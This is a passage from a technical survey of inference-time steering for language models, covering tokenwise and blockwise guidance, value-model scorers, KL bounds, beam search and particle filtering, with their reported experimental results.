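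The guarantee is limited because the reward is whatever the tuning instilled, including its mistakes, and because the soft value assumes that the small untuned model is generating the text, whereas the method is meant to steer a larger one. For token-by-token steering, the program multiplies the large generator's probabilities by the small models' probability ratio, raised to a chosen power, so all the models must share a vocabulary.

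Liu and colleagues compared the ratio with an explicit value model trained on copied final labels. In their fairest comparison, they built both scorers from Llama-2-7B and the same preference data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-turbo on 805 instructions, with GPT-4-turbo also acting as the judge. The block methods keep two prefixes and extend each in two ways, 30 tokens at a time.

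| Guidance | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 25.6% |
| Ratio, each token | 11.5% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| Ratio, each block | 12.4% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 28.8% |
| Trained value model, each block | 13.3% | 19.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| Ratio for tokens, value model for blocks | 15.9% | 21.7% | 26.5% | 30.0% |

The trained value model was the better scorer for choosing blocks with all four generators. When used to choose tokens, it barely affected the Llama generators and made Mistral's replies much worse, with their average score from an independent reward model falling from 2.05 to −0.85. Integrated Value Guidance combines the two scorers and uses each for the task it does better, but it improved on the value model alone only for the two Llama generators.

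Liu and colleagues say they have no theory for this pattern. One plausible reason is that a single token usually changes the expected reward very little, so a trained value model's errors can easily be larger than the difference. Over 30 tokens, the differences can grow. The ratio should be more precise for single tokens because it comes from two language models trained directly to fit next-token probabilities.

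Liu and colleagues also tried computing the ratio with a public pair of Tulu models, which required no new training. Steering tokens with this pair changed the win rates by between −0.9 and +0.1 points, and ranking blocks with it raised them by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Computing the ratio requires running two extra models at every token, whereas the value model runs once per block. They conclude that block-by-block search alone may be the more efficient choice in practice.

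## Steering a single output token by token or block by block

A program that uses a scorer needs a rule for acting on its scores. The two simplest rules build a single output from start to finish. Tokenwise guidance adjusts the generator's probabilities before sampling each token. Blockwise guidance samples several short continuations from the generator and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Reweighting each token

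Tokenwise guidance repeats four steps until the generator produces its end token:

1. Run the generator on the prefix $s$ to get a probability $P(t \mid s)$ for each possible next token $t$.
2. Append each candidate token to the prefix and score the result, which gives $V(st)$.
3. Multiply each probability by $e^{wV(st)}$ and rescale the products so that they sum to one.
4. Draw a token from the new probabilities and append it.

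The guidance strength $w$ equals $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. If $V$ is the exact soft value, the finished outputs follow the tilted distribution.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. At strength 2, the multipliers are $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$. The products are about 0.895, 0.815 and 0.605, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The first token is still the most likely, but only by a small margin. The table shows the results at other strengths.

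| Strength | First token | Second token | Third token | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

Raising the strength from 5 to 10 adds only 0.16 to the average score but more than doubles the KL divergence. It also makes the program more sensitive to scoring errors. If the scorer overrates a token by 0.1, the error multiplies the token's weight by 1.2 at strength 2 and by 2.7 at strength 10. Such errors can compound over a long output.

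### What the scorer costs

A scorer with a single output has to run once per candidate token, so programs usually score only a shortlist of the generator's top candidates. Even then, when Rashid and colleagues ran Controlled Decoding with ten candidates per step, about 603 of the 663 calls per summary were to the scorer. Tokens outside the shortlist also get a probability of zero, however high they would have scored. In the example above, a shortlist of two would exclude the best-scoring token and give the other two probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 at strength 2.

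*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduced the computation needed for each scorer call. Its scorer processes text only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change the internal results for earlier tokens, and the program can store and reuse them. With this cache, scoring 20 candidates at each of 100 steps means processing 2,000 tokens instead of about 101,000, not counting the prompt. However, the stored results take up memory, and copying them for each candidate slows generation.

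The extra computation is then roughly the number of candidates times the ratio of scorer size to generator size. Deng and Raffel's scorer was GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. Guided decoding took 3.4 times as much computation as unguided decoding with GPT-2 Large as the generator, but only about 3% more with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

They trained one scorer on 2 million comments with human toxicity ratings and used it to steer GPT-2 Large. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these scores was lower than for any other method they tested, including several that retrained the generator, but stronger guidance made the text less fluent. Toxicity is probably a favourable case for token-by-token guidance, because a single word can make a text toxic.

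### Choosing among blocks

Blockwise best-of-$K$, which Mudgal and colleagues proposed alongside their tokenwise rule, works as follows:

1. From the current prefix, sample $K$ separate continuations of $M$ tokens from the unmodified generator.
2. Score the $K$ longer prefixes.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the program keeps a continuation that contains the end token.

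For a 256-token reply with $K = 6$ and $M = 32$, the program calls the scorer 48 times over eight blocks, compared with 2,560 times for tokenwise guidance with ten candidates. But the generator writes 1,536 tokens instead of 256. Blockwise guidance therefore moves most of the work from the scorer to the generator, which suits generators that can write several continuations in parallel.

The block rule uses only the order of the scores. In the three-token example, with $M = 1$ and $K = 2$, the program picks the first token only if both draws produce it, which has probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. It picks the third if either draw produces it, which has probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, and it picks the second with the remaining probability of 0.45. Changing the third token's score from 0.9 to 90 would not change these probabilities. A scorer that ranks prefixes well but scales its scores badly is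 therefore safer to use here than in the tokenwise rule.

The block length $M$ affects latency, the number of choices, and how much new text the scorer has to judge. No text can appear until the first block is finished, and the number of choices is the output length divided by $M$. Six continuations of two tokens may be nearly identical, and any real difference between them may be smaller than the scorer's error. Six continuations of 100 tokens are easier to tell apart, but the program discards more text at each choice and can't intervene halfway through a block that is going wrong.

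If $M$ is at least the length of the output, there is only one block, and the method is exactly best-of-$K$. An ordinary reward model is then the right scorer.

### How far selection moves the output

Neither $K$ nor $M$ directly sets a KL divergence, but a formula gives a limit on it. Give each of the generator's outputs a rank $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Ordinary samples are spread evenly over this range. The best of $K$ samples has density $Ku^{K-1}$, so its KL divergence from the generator is

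$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(Ku^{K-1}\right)\right] = \log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

because the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/K$.

Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator that tosses a fair coin, with heads as the better output. More tosses can at most make heads certain, so the KL divergence from the original generator never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit.

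The formula overstates the divergence when the same output can appear more than once among the $K$ samples. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$. With $K = 6$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is 0.06 nats. The formula is therefore a tight bound for long, varied blocks, but it can be loose for single tokens or wherever one continuation has nearly all the probability.

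For blockwise selection, Beirami and colleagues multiply the bound by the expected number of blocks:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{\text{output length}}{M} \right\rceil\right]\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

With $K = 6$, each block adds at most $\log 6 - 5/6 \approx 0.96$ nats of divergence, so eight blocks add at most about 7.7. By the same formula, ordinary best-of-$K$ would need about 5,800 finished drafts to reach 7.7 nats, whereas blockwise selection generates the equivalent of six. Blockwise selection is therefore efficient, but it can also diverge too far even with a modest $K$. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because they expected heavier steering to overfit the reward.

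### The Controlled Decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues tested both rules on PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models at the time, with scorers built from the same model. They used three rewards: the length of a reply, a learned score for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a learned score for summary quality. They compared guidance with best-of-$K$ and with generators retrained by PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO. For each method, they plotted the gain against the KL divergence. For the selection methods, the plots used the upper bounds above instead of the actual divergences, which put those methods at a slight disadvantage.

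Length was a deliberately clean test, because a program can measure it exactly, leaving no flawed reward model to exploit. Tokenwise guidance gave a better trade-off than all three retraining methods, and blockwise guidance with the bootstrapped scorer did better still. At $K = 6$, the blockwise method matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. The formula gives about 2.9 nats for best-of-50, so the blockwise replies probably averaged only about three blocks.

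Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared the steered replies with unsteered ones. Tokenwise guidance did little better than the retrained baselines. Blockwise guidance did substantially better than them with either kind of scorer, but still did worse than best-of-$K$. The results for summaries were similar, with blockwise guidance ahead of IPO but behind best-of-$K$.

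Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between choosing tokens and choosing blocks when they used 124-million-parameter models to steer larger GPT-2 generators. Their trained value model clearly improved both sentiment and summaries when used to choose blocks, but had little effect on sentiment when used to choose tokens. This is in tension with Deng and Raffel's results, in which tokenwise guidance changed the sentiment of GPT-2 Large more than earlier tokenwise methods did. Deng and Raffel trained their scorer on millions of product and film reviews, which may explain some of the difference.

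The best block length depends on whether one wants to limit sampling or KL divergence. On the helpfulness test, Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave a worse win rate for the same KL divergence. They tried nothing longer than 32 tokens, since the savings over best-of-$K$ would disappear. The results in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) seem to favor short blocks. With 16-token blocks and 256-token replies, $K = 4$ beat best-of-16 on the lowest of several rewards while generating a quarter as much text. But this comparison accounted for the amount of sampling and not the divergence, which can reach 10.2 nats for sixteen blocks at $K = 4$, against 1.8 for best-of-16. Short blocks therefore give more reward per sample, but probably not more per nat.

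Guidance can also start from an already tuned generator. In Mudgal and colleagues' helpfulness test, blockwise guidance of a DPO-tuned model with $K = 8$ did about as well as guidance of the original model with $K = 32$. Both totalled roughly 5 nats, and for the DPO-tuned model half of that came from the tuning. Blockwise guidance and ordinary best-of-$K$ did equally well when both used the DPO-tuned model with $K = 4$. On length, however, blockwise guidance of the original model beat best-of-$K$ on a DPO-tuned one at $K = 4$, 8 and 16.

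These experiments show that the method works, but not how well it would work on a modern system. The main generator was tiny even for 2023. The scorer also worked without retraining on two larger PaLM 2 models, where it performed about as well as best-of-$K$, but one test covered only length and the other only helpfulness and harmlessness. The divergences also imply only two or three blocks per reply at the settings reported, far fewer than the hundreds of choices involved in steering a reasoning trace.

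### Combining several scorers

Because the generator's weights stay frozen, a program can change the goal between requests. Mudgal and colleagues demonstrated this with their helpfulness and length scorers. Choosing blocks by helpfulness alone made replies longer. Adding a negative weight on length brought them back to their usual length but lost some of the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the generator instead would have required a new run for each weighting of the two scores.

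Adding the scores is exact for expected rewards, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but not for soft values. Suppose half of a prefix's completions are polite and half are correct, with a reward of 1 for each quality, and take $\beta = 0.1$. Each soft value is about 0.93, so the sum is about 1.86 however much the two halves overlap. The true soft value for the combined reward is about 1.93 if the polite completions are also the correct ones, but 1 if no completion is both, because every completion then has a total reward of 1.

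That leaves the question of how to choose the weights. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive one from a safety budget. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. It maximises the usual reward minus the KL penalty, subject to the condition that the average cost stays below a limit $\tau$. The standard way to handle such a condition is to fold it into the score:

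$$r_\lambda(x) = r(x) - \lambda\, c(x)$$

The price of harm, $\lambda$, is the number that minimises

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,e^{r_\lambda(x)/\beta}\right] + \lambda\tau$$

The slope of $g$ is $\tau$ minus the average cost under the tilted distribution. Raising $\lambda$ never raises that cost, so a binary search finds the $\lambda$ at which the cost equals the limit $\tau$. The program samples replies to a small set of prompts once, then reweights them for each $\lambda$ it tries.

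For example, suppose that half the replies to a prompt are risky, with reward 2 and cost 1, and half are cautious, with reward 1 and cost 0. At $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the tilted distribution gives a risky reply 73% of the time. An average cost of 0.2 requires the odds of a risky reply, $e^{1-\lambda}$, to be 1 to 4, so $\lambda \approx 2.4$.

Chittepu and colleagues regard $\lambda$ as exact for methods that select whole replies, such as best-of-$N$, and as a heuristic for tokenwise guidance. The claim of exactness is slightly too strong, because best-of-$N$ only approximates the tilted distribution. In the example, best-of-4 would return the cautious reply whenever one appeared among its four samples, for an average cost of about 0.06 instead of 0.2. In their tests with two 3-billion-parameter generators, however, the chosen $\lambda$ fell at the boundary. Smaller values broke the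 limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

Their comparison of methods is less encouraging for tokenwise guidance. Separate reward and cost models scored replies to 1,024 prompts. Among the methods that left the Llama generator frozen, best-of-$N$ with the calibrated score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding made replies less harmful but less helpful than the unsteered generator's. Safe-RLHF, which retrains the generator under the same kind of limit, did best overall.

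When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies instead, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference to best-of-$N$. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single measure of quality, and its two ratings did correlate at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Their explanation is reasonable, but the flat result could also mean that some of the measured safety gain is specific to learned cost models.

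### Proposing tokens with gradients

Both rules depend on the generator to propose good candidates. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes a method, GGRO, that uses the reward model to propose some of them. GGRO waits until the generator's next-token probabilities have high entropy. It then uses the gradient of the reward to estimate, in one backward pass, how each token in the vocabulary would change the score. It inserts the most promising "nudging token" and lets the generator continue until the entropy is high again. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. Since the inserted token can be one the generator would hardly ever choose, the KL bounds for selection don't apply.

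The table compares GGRO with best-of-64 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator. The last column shows GGRO with the gradient step removed, so that the generator proposes every segment itself. That column comes from a separate ablation, in which the full method scored 54.0%, 95.0% and 26.0%.

| Test | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | GGRO | No gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (accuracy) | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% | 52.9% |
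| ARC-Challenge (accuracy) | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| Harmful requests (attack success) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% | 38.0% |

Most of the gain on the two question-answering tests comes from choosing among segments, since the version without gradients does about as well as best-of-64. The gradients matter much more on the safety test, where the attacker starts the reply with words that go along with a harmful request. The generator may then continue with a refusal too rarely for selection alone to work. GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6.0% for the unsteered generator.

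GGRO's advantage shrank with a 3-billion-parameter generator and a weaker reward model. GGRO scored 44.6% on MMLU-Pro against 44.2% for best-of-64, the two methods tied on ARC-Challenge, and attacks still succeeded 59.4% of the time. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions with the 8-billion-parameter generator, GGRO took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293. GGRO was slower for short chat replies, taking 252 minutes against 201.

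## Keeping several candidates alive: beam search, particle filtering and tree search

Blockwise guidance keeps only one continuation at each choice, so a single scoring error can commit the rest of the output to a poor prefix. If the program keeps several prefixes instead, one that ranked second after the first block can still rank first after the next. Beam search, particle filtering and tree search all keep several prefixes, but they divide the computation among them differently.

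### Beam search

1. Sample $N$ first blocks from the prompt and score the resulting prefixes.
2. Keep the $B$ prefixes with the highest scores and delete the rest.
3. Extend each kept prefix in $w = N/B$ different ways and score the $N$ results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every kept prefix is a finished output, then choose an answer from among them.

"Beam width" usually means $B$, the number of prefixes kept, but Wang and colleagues use it for $w$, the number of ways each prefix is extended. With $N = 8$, their width of 2 keeps four prefixes and extends each in two ways. A width of $N$ keeps only one prefix, which makes the search equivalent to blockwise best-of-$N$.

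Beam search looks for a high-scoring output and doesn't try to sample fairly. It always discards a prefix that falls below the cutoff, even if the score is only slightly too low. The surviving prefixes can also become too similar. With $B = 4$ and $w = 2$, all four can descend from a single prefix after two rounds. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) reduces this risk by splitting the budget among several independent beam searches, each of which ranks only its own prefixes.

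The program also needs a rule for choosing among the finished outputs. It can take the highest-scoring one, as in best-of-$N$, or use a weighted majority vote, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In such a vote, three solutions that reach 12, with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, would beat one that reaches 24 with a score of 0.9.

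### Value-Guided Search on competition mathematics

Value-Guided Search, by Wang and colleagues, combines beam search, DVTS and a weighted vote. Its scorer is their 1.5-billion-parameter value model, trained only on final labels. They used a width of 2 and blocks of 4,096 tokens. They tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 30 problems from each. The table shows accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a budget of 256 generations per problem.

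| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.0% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 69.6% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Search, then weighted vote | 72.0% | 46.7% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 45.7% |

The value model adds 6.0 points in total. Of these, 3.5 come from generating 256 ordinary solutions and weighting the votes, which requires no steering. Steering adds the other 2.5 points, or about three problems out of 120. The averages have standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the gain from steering is not very certain.

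A separate test gives better evidence that the steering works. Wang and colleagues ran the same search with the same final weighted vote, but chose at random which blocks to keep. This was less accurate than value-guided choices across the budgets they tried, and a mixture of random and guided searches had accuracy roughly in between. However, when the program returned the single highest-scoring solution instead of the vote's winner, search did no better than ordinary best-of-$N$.

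The preprint's abstract gives a budget of 64 generations for the 45.7% result, while its results table gives 256. The correct figure is almost certainly 256, since the main text also uses it. The published version's abstract omits the sentence.

The gain shrank with the 14-billion-parameter generator, for which plain majority voting beat search on AIME 2025.

Wang and colleagues also tried block lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, and 4,096 was best at all three budgets. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, so at that length the search made only two or three choices before the end of a typical response, rather than one at every token. Scoring this rarely took well under 1% of the generator's computation.

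Part of the benefit may come from finishing within the length limit rather than from recognizing good mathematics. As many as half of the unguided responses hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, often without giving an answer. The value model learned to treat unfinished responses as failures, so it should favor prefixes whose continuations are likely to finish soon.

Search helped less with other scorers. With a reward model trained on comparisons from the same data, search raised the average from 40.6% for weighted voting to 42.3%. With each of the two step-scoring PRMs that Wang and colleagues tested, it added only 0.4 points.

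### Particle filtering

Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, replaces the fixed cut-off with a lottery. Each of its $N$ prefixes is called a particle.

1. Extend every prefix by one token or block, sampling from the generator.
2. Give each prefix a weight equal to its new value divided by its old value.
3. Fill $N$ places for the next round by drawing from these prefixes with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
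4. Repeat until the outputs are finished.

Suppose four prefixes each have a value of 0.5, and the next block changes their values to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The weights add up to 4, so dividing each by 4 gives the copying probabilities. The last column shows the chance that four independent draws all miss a given prefix.

| Prefix | New value | Weight | Copying probability | Chance of disappearing |
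|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 13% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 41% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 66% |
| D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 24% |

A beam search that kept two of these prefixes would always keep A and D. Particle filtering usually makes more copies of A, but the weakest prefix, C, still survives about a third of the time.

Dividing by the old value prevents the program from counting the same progress twice. If A stays at 0.8 in the next round, its weight is 1, because the previous round already gave it extra copies. Multiplying the weights over a whole output cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final reward divided by the value of the prompt. With enough particles, each finished output's share of the particles is therefore proportional to its probability under the generator times its reward. For pass-or-fail rewards, the particles are then a fair sample of the generator's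 correct outputs. Replacing the reward with $e^{r/\beta}$ and the value with the exponential value $W$ gives the tilted distribution.

The cancellation works even if the intermediate scores are wrong, provided that the last score is the true reward. Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) point out in *LatticeSMC* that a poor prefix score then leaves the target unchanged but makes the weights noisier. With a finite number of particles, this extra noise can ruin the approximation.

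Programs often depart from the fair-sampling recipe. In mathematics, they commonly return the highest-scoring particle instead of a random one. Some also weight particles differently. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses the exponential of the current score, without dividing by the old one. A solution's overall weight then depends on its scores at every step, so the method favours solutions that score well throughout.

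### When to copy

Copying reduces variety even when it is fair. If 32 prefixes have equal weights, there is no reason to drop any, but 32 independent draws will miss about 36% of them and leave roughly 20 different prefixes. One remedy is systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly. In the example, A would always get one or two copies, and B's chance of disappearing would fall from 41% to 20%.

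Another is to copy only when the weights have become very uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the copying probability of prefix $i$. It equals $N$ when the weights are equal and 1 when a single prefix has all the weight. For the four prefixes above it is about 3.3. Programs such as the one in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) copy only when the ESS falls below a threshold. With a threshold of half the particles, here 2, the program would skip the copying step and multiply the current weights by the next round's.

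Wang, Wang and Cai compared this gated copying with a greedy rule, similar to beam search, that keeps the best quarter of the candidates and makes four copies of each. One of their generators produces dances in five-second chunks. They ran each method on it with 32 candidates and four chunks, and returned the best finished dance. A program computed the rewards exactly, so they used no learned scorer.

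| Reward | Best-of-32 | Greedy copying | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the beat | 0.354 | 0.415 | 0.428 |
| Repeating earlier moves | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.947 |

The repetition reward compares each chunk with the one two places earlier, so it gives no information until the third chunk. The greedy rule still discards three-quarters of the candidates before then, and it scores below best-of-32. The effective sample size (ESS) gate prevents resampling until the weights start to differ.

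Greedier selection was better for matching the beat, where every chunk has an informative score. Keeping only the best candidate at each boundary reached 0.473, the highest result for that reward. The greedy rule that kept a quarter of the candidates also beat particle filtering when there were only two to eight candidates. Particle filtering's advantage was clearest when useful scores arrived late.

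The rule for choosing the final output mattered almost as much. Drawing a dance at random according to the final weights, as fair sampling requires, lowered particle filtering's beat score from 0.428 to 0.385.

### How many particles the theory requires

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that particle filtering samples accurately under two conditions. Each output has $H$ steps, where a step can be a token or a block.

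The first condition, coverage at each step, requires that no step multiplies the true value of a prefix by more than $C_{\text{act}}$. This means that ideal steering never makes a next step more than $C_{\text{act}}$ times as likely as the generator does. In the worked example, the largest increase is from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6.

The other condition limits the scorer's error. Let $V$ be the true value and $\hat V$ the scorer's estimate. At each length, the condition is

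$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right]\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\hat V}\right] - 1 \le C_{\chi^2}$$

where the averages run over the prefixes that ideal steering would produce. The left side, a chi-squared divergence, is zero for a perfect scorer. It is also zero for one that overrates every prefix by the same factor, since that doesn't affect the comparison between them. If the scorer doubles the value of half the prefixes and halves the value of the rest, it is $1.25 \times 1.25 - 1 \approx 0.56$.

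With $N$ particles, the error is then at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}$$

The error here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the sampler and the target assign to any set of outputs. With 20 steps, $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and the scorer just described, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 125,000 particles. With 32 particles the bound is 6.25, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1. The formula is more useful for showing that doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of particles needed for the same guarantee.

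Some of this growth is unavoidable. Golowich and colleagues show that even with a perfect scorer and $C_{\text{act}} = 2$, the number of particles must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$ to keep the error small. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 raises that requirement tenfold. With a perfect scorer, the exact token-by-token rule needs only one prefix. Particle filtering needs more because places in the population are limited, so a prefix's survival depends partly on which other prefixes happen to be there.

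Their alternative accepts or rejects each extension independently of the others. The program picks a random prefix from the current population, extends it, and accepts the result with probability $\hat V(\text{new})/(\eta\,\hat V(\text{old}))$, repeating until it has $N$ accepted prefixes. With $\eta = 2$, the extensions in the example would have acceptance probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. A single particle is then enough if the scorer is perfect. The expected work is $\eta$ times that of ordinary particle filtering, and $\eta$ must be at least the largest factor by which the scorer's value can increase in one step.

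Imperfect scorers are harder to deal with. Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of particles needed by any particle method that chooses its prefixes at each step without using scores from later steps. Even if every score is within a factor of about 20 of the truth, this number must grow nearly as fast as $\log H$. With fewer than about $\log H/(4\log\log H)$ particles, the method will, on some problems, almost entirely miss outputs that should appear at least half the time.

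That result matters more in theory than in practice. The theorem applies only to sufficiently long outputs, and at $H = 10{,}000$ the formula gives about one particle, far below the $H^2$ in the upper bound. The proof still shows that looking further ahead could be valuable, because without it no fixed number of particles is enough for every length. Backtracking, which deletes recent text, can also limit such errors, but it works one step at a time, whereas particle filtering can extend all its prefixes in parallel.

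### What happened on mathematics problems

Golowich and colleagues first checked the theory in a setting where they could compute the true values. They had a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model write short texts from one prompt, and used particle filtering to make them resemble the model's output for another prompt. As the theory predicts, the sampling error with 32 particles rose as the two prompts' output distributions moved further apart and as the scorer became less accurate.

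They then used Zhang and colleagues' PRM to guide a small Qwen generator on MATH500. They ran each method 100 times per problem, using 32 particles for particle filtering and 32 independent solutions for best-of-32. Both returned the highest-scoring solution. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and results on AIME were similar. This per-problem comparison is stronger evidence than a higher average, because a method can raise the average while lowering accuracy on many problems.

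But the measured quality of the scorer did not predict success. For ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues made the PRM's scores more or less extreme and estimated the chi-squared divergence for each version. Versions with a larger divergence, which indicates a worse scorer, often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that more extreme scores remove more wrong solutions but also lose some kinds of correct solution. That loss counts as an error when the goal is to sample fairly, but solving a problem takes only one correct solution.

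The result comes from only ten problems, and the experiment changed the scale of one PRM rather than comparing good PRMs with bad ones. Still, it shows a mismatch between the theory and its main use. The theory measures how faithfully a method reproduces a distribution, but a mathematics test requires only one correct answer. The theorem also assumes that the last score is the true reward, whereas in these tests the PRM also scored the finished solutions.

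### When the candidates become copies of one another

Repeated copying can leave many particles with few distinct histories. The copies diverge once the generator extends them, but they all share any mistake made before the copying. The ESS can't reveal this problem because the program resets all the weights to be equal after copying, which makes the ESS equal $N$ even if every particle is a copy of the same prefix.

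In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues ran 32 particles on MATH500 with standard systematic resampling and ended with an average of only 13.0 different solutions per problem. Their weights came from the generator's own probabilities instead of a learned scorer, but the copying step works the same way. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes the same mismatch between ESS and diversity in diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right.

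Ahmadi and colleagues used a gentler rule called Chopthin, which leaves prefixes with medium weights alone, splits only the heaviest, and randomly removes some of the lightest. Weights can stay unequal afterwards, as long as the largest is no more than about six times the smallest. The average number of different solutions rose to 15.2. With Chopthin, the final population contained at least one correct solution for a larger share of problems in 13 of the 15 pairings of three generators with five benchmarks. The effect on final answers was weaker, as accuracy under the same majority vote improved in nine pairings and fell in four.

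Giannone and colleagues focus on the early steps, when a PRM's confident scores can make the program commit to a few prefixes too soon. Their *entropic particle filtering* flattens the copying probabilities when the ESS is low. At step $t$ of a maximum $T$, it divides every score by a temperature

$$\frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

before taking the exponential. Suppose that one of four prefixes scores 3 and the others 0. The standard rule copies the leader with probability 0.87, and systematic resampling gives it three or four of the four places. The ESS is about 1.3, so a tenth of the way through, the temperature is about 2.7. The leader's probability then falls to 0.50 and it gets at most two places.

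Giannone and colleagues apply this rule only during the first half of the steps, and only when the ESS is at most $N/2$. The temperature is therefore never below 1 while the rule is active, so it can only flatten the probabilities.

The results are mixed. The table gives two averages of AIME accuracy over budgets of 2 to 32 particles, one weighted toward small budgets and the other toward large ones. Both methods used the same 7-billion-parameter PRM.

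| Contest and generator | Small budgets: standard | Small budgets: entropic | Large budgets: standard | Large budgets: entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.0% | 5.6% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 16.1% | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.9% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 7B | 17.6% | 22.0% | 21.6% | 28.8% |

In every row of this table, the gain is larger at large budgets, although Giannone and colleagues say that the method helps most at small ones. At small budgets, the repair lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 for both generators. This makes some sense, because with two or four particles there is little diversity to preserve, and flattening the probabilities mostly discards information from the scorer.

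The length allowed for solutions seems to matter too. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator on AIME 2025 and a limit of 12,000 tokens, entropic filtering scored 38.9% against 26.6% for the standard method. With a limit of 4,000, it scored 18.9% against 20.0%. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences could easily be chance, but the gain at 12,000 tokens is hard to attribute to chance alone.

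### Telling rivals apart

Flattening the scores can't help if they rank the candidates wrongly. Wang, Wang and Cai show that a standard accuracy test can easily miss this problem. They trained a scorer to forecast the repetition reward that the rest of a dance would earn. Across different pieces of music, its forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the outcome. But every particle in a run shares the same music, so what the scorer learned about which pieces lead to high rewards cancels out of the copying probabilities.

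The scorer was almost useless for comparing candidates for the same piece. After the first chunk, its correlation with a much better forecast, made from 16 roll-outs per candidate, was −0.04. In particle filtering with 32 candidates, adding the scorer lowered the reward by 0.053 compared with using only the rewards already earned. Adding the roll-out forecast instead raised it by 0.058, so a good forecast could help.

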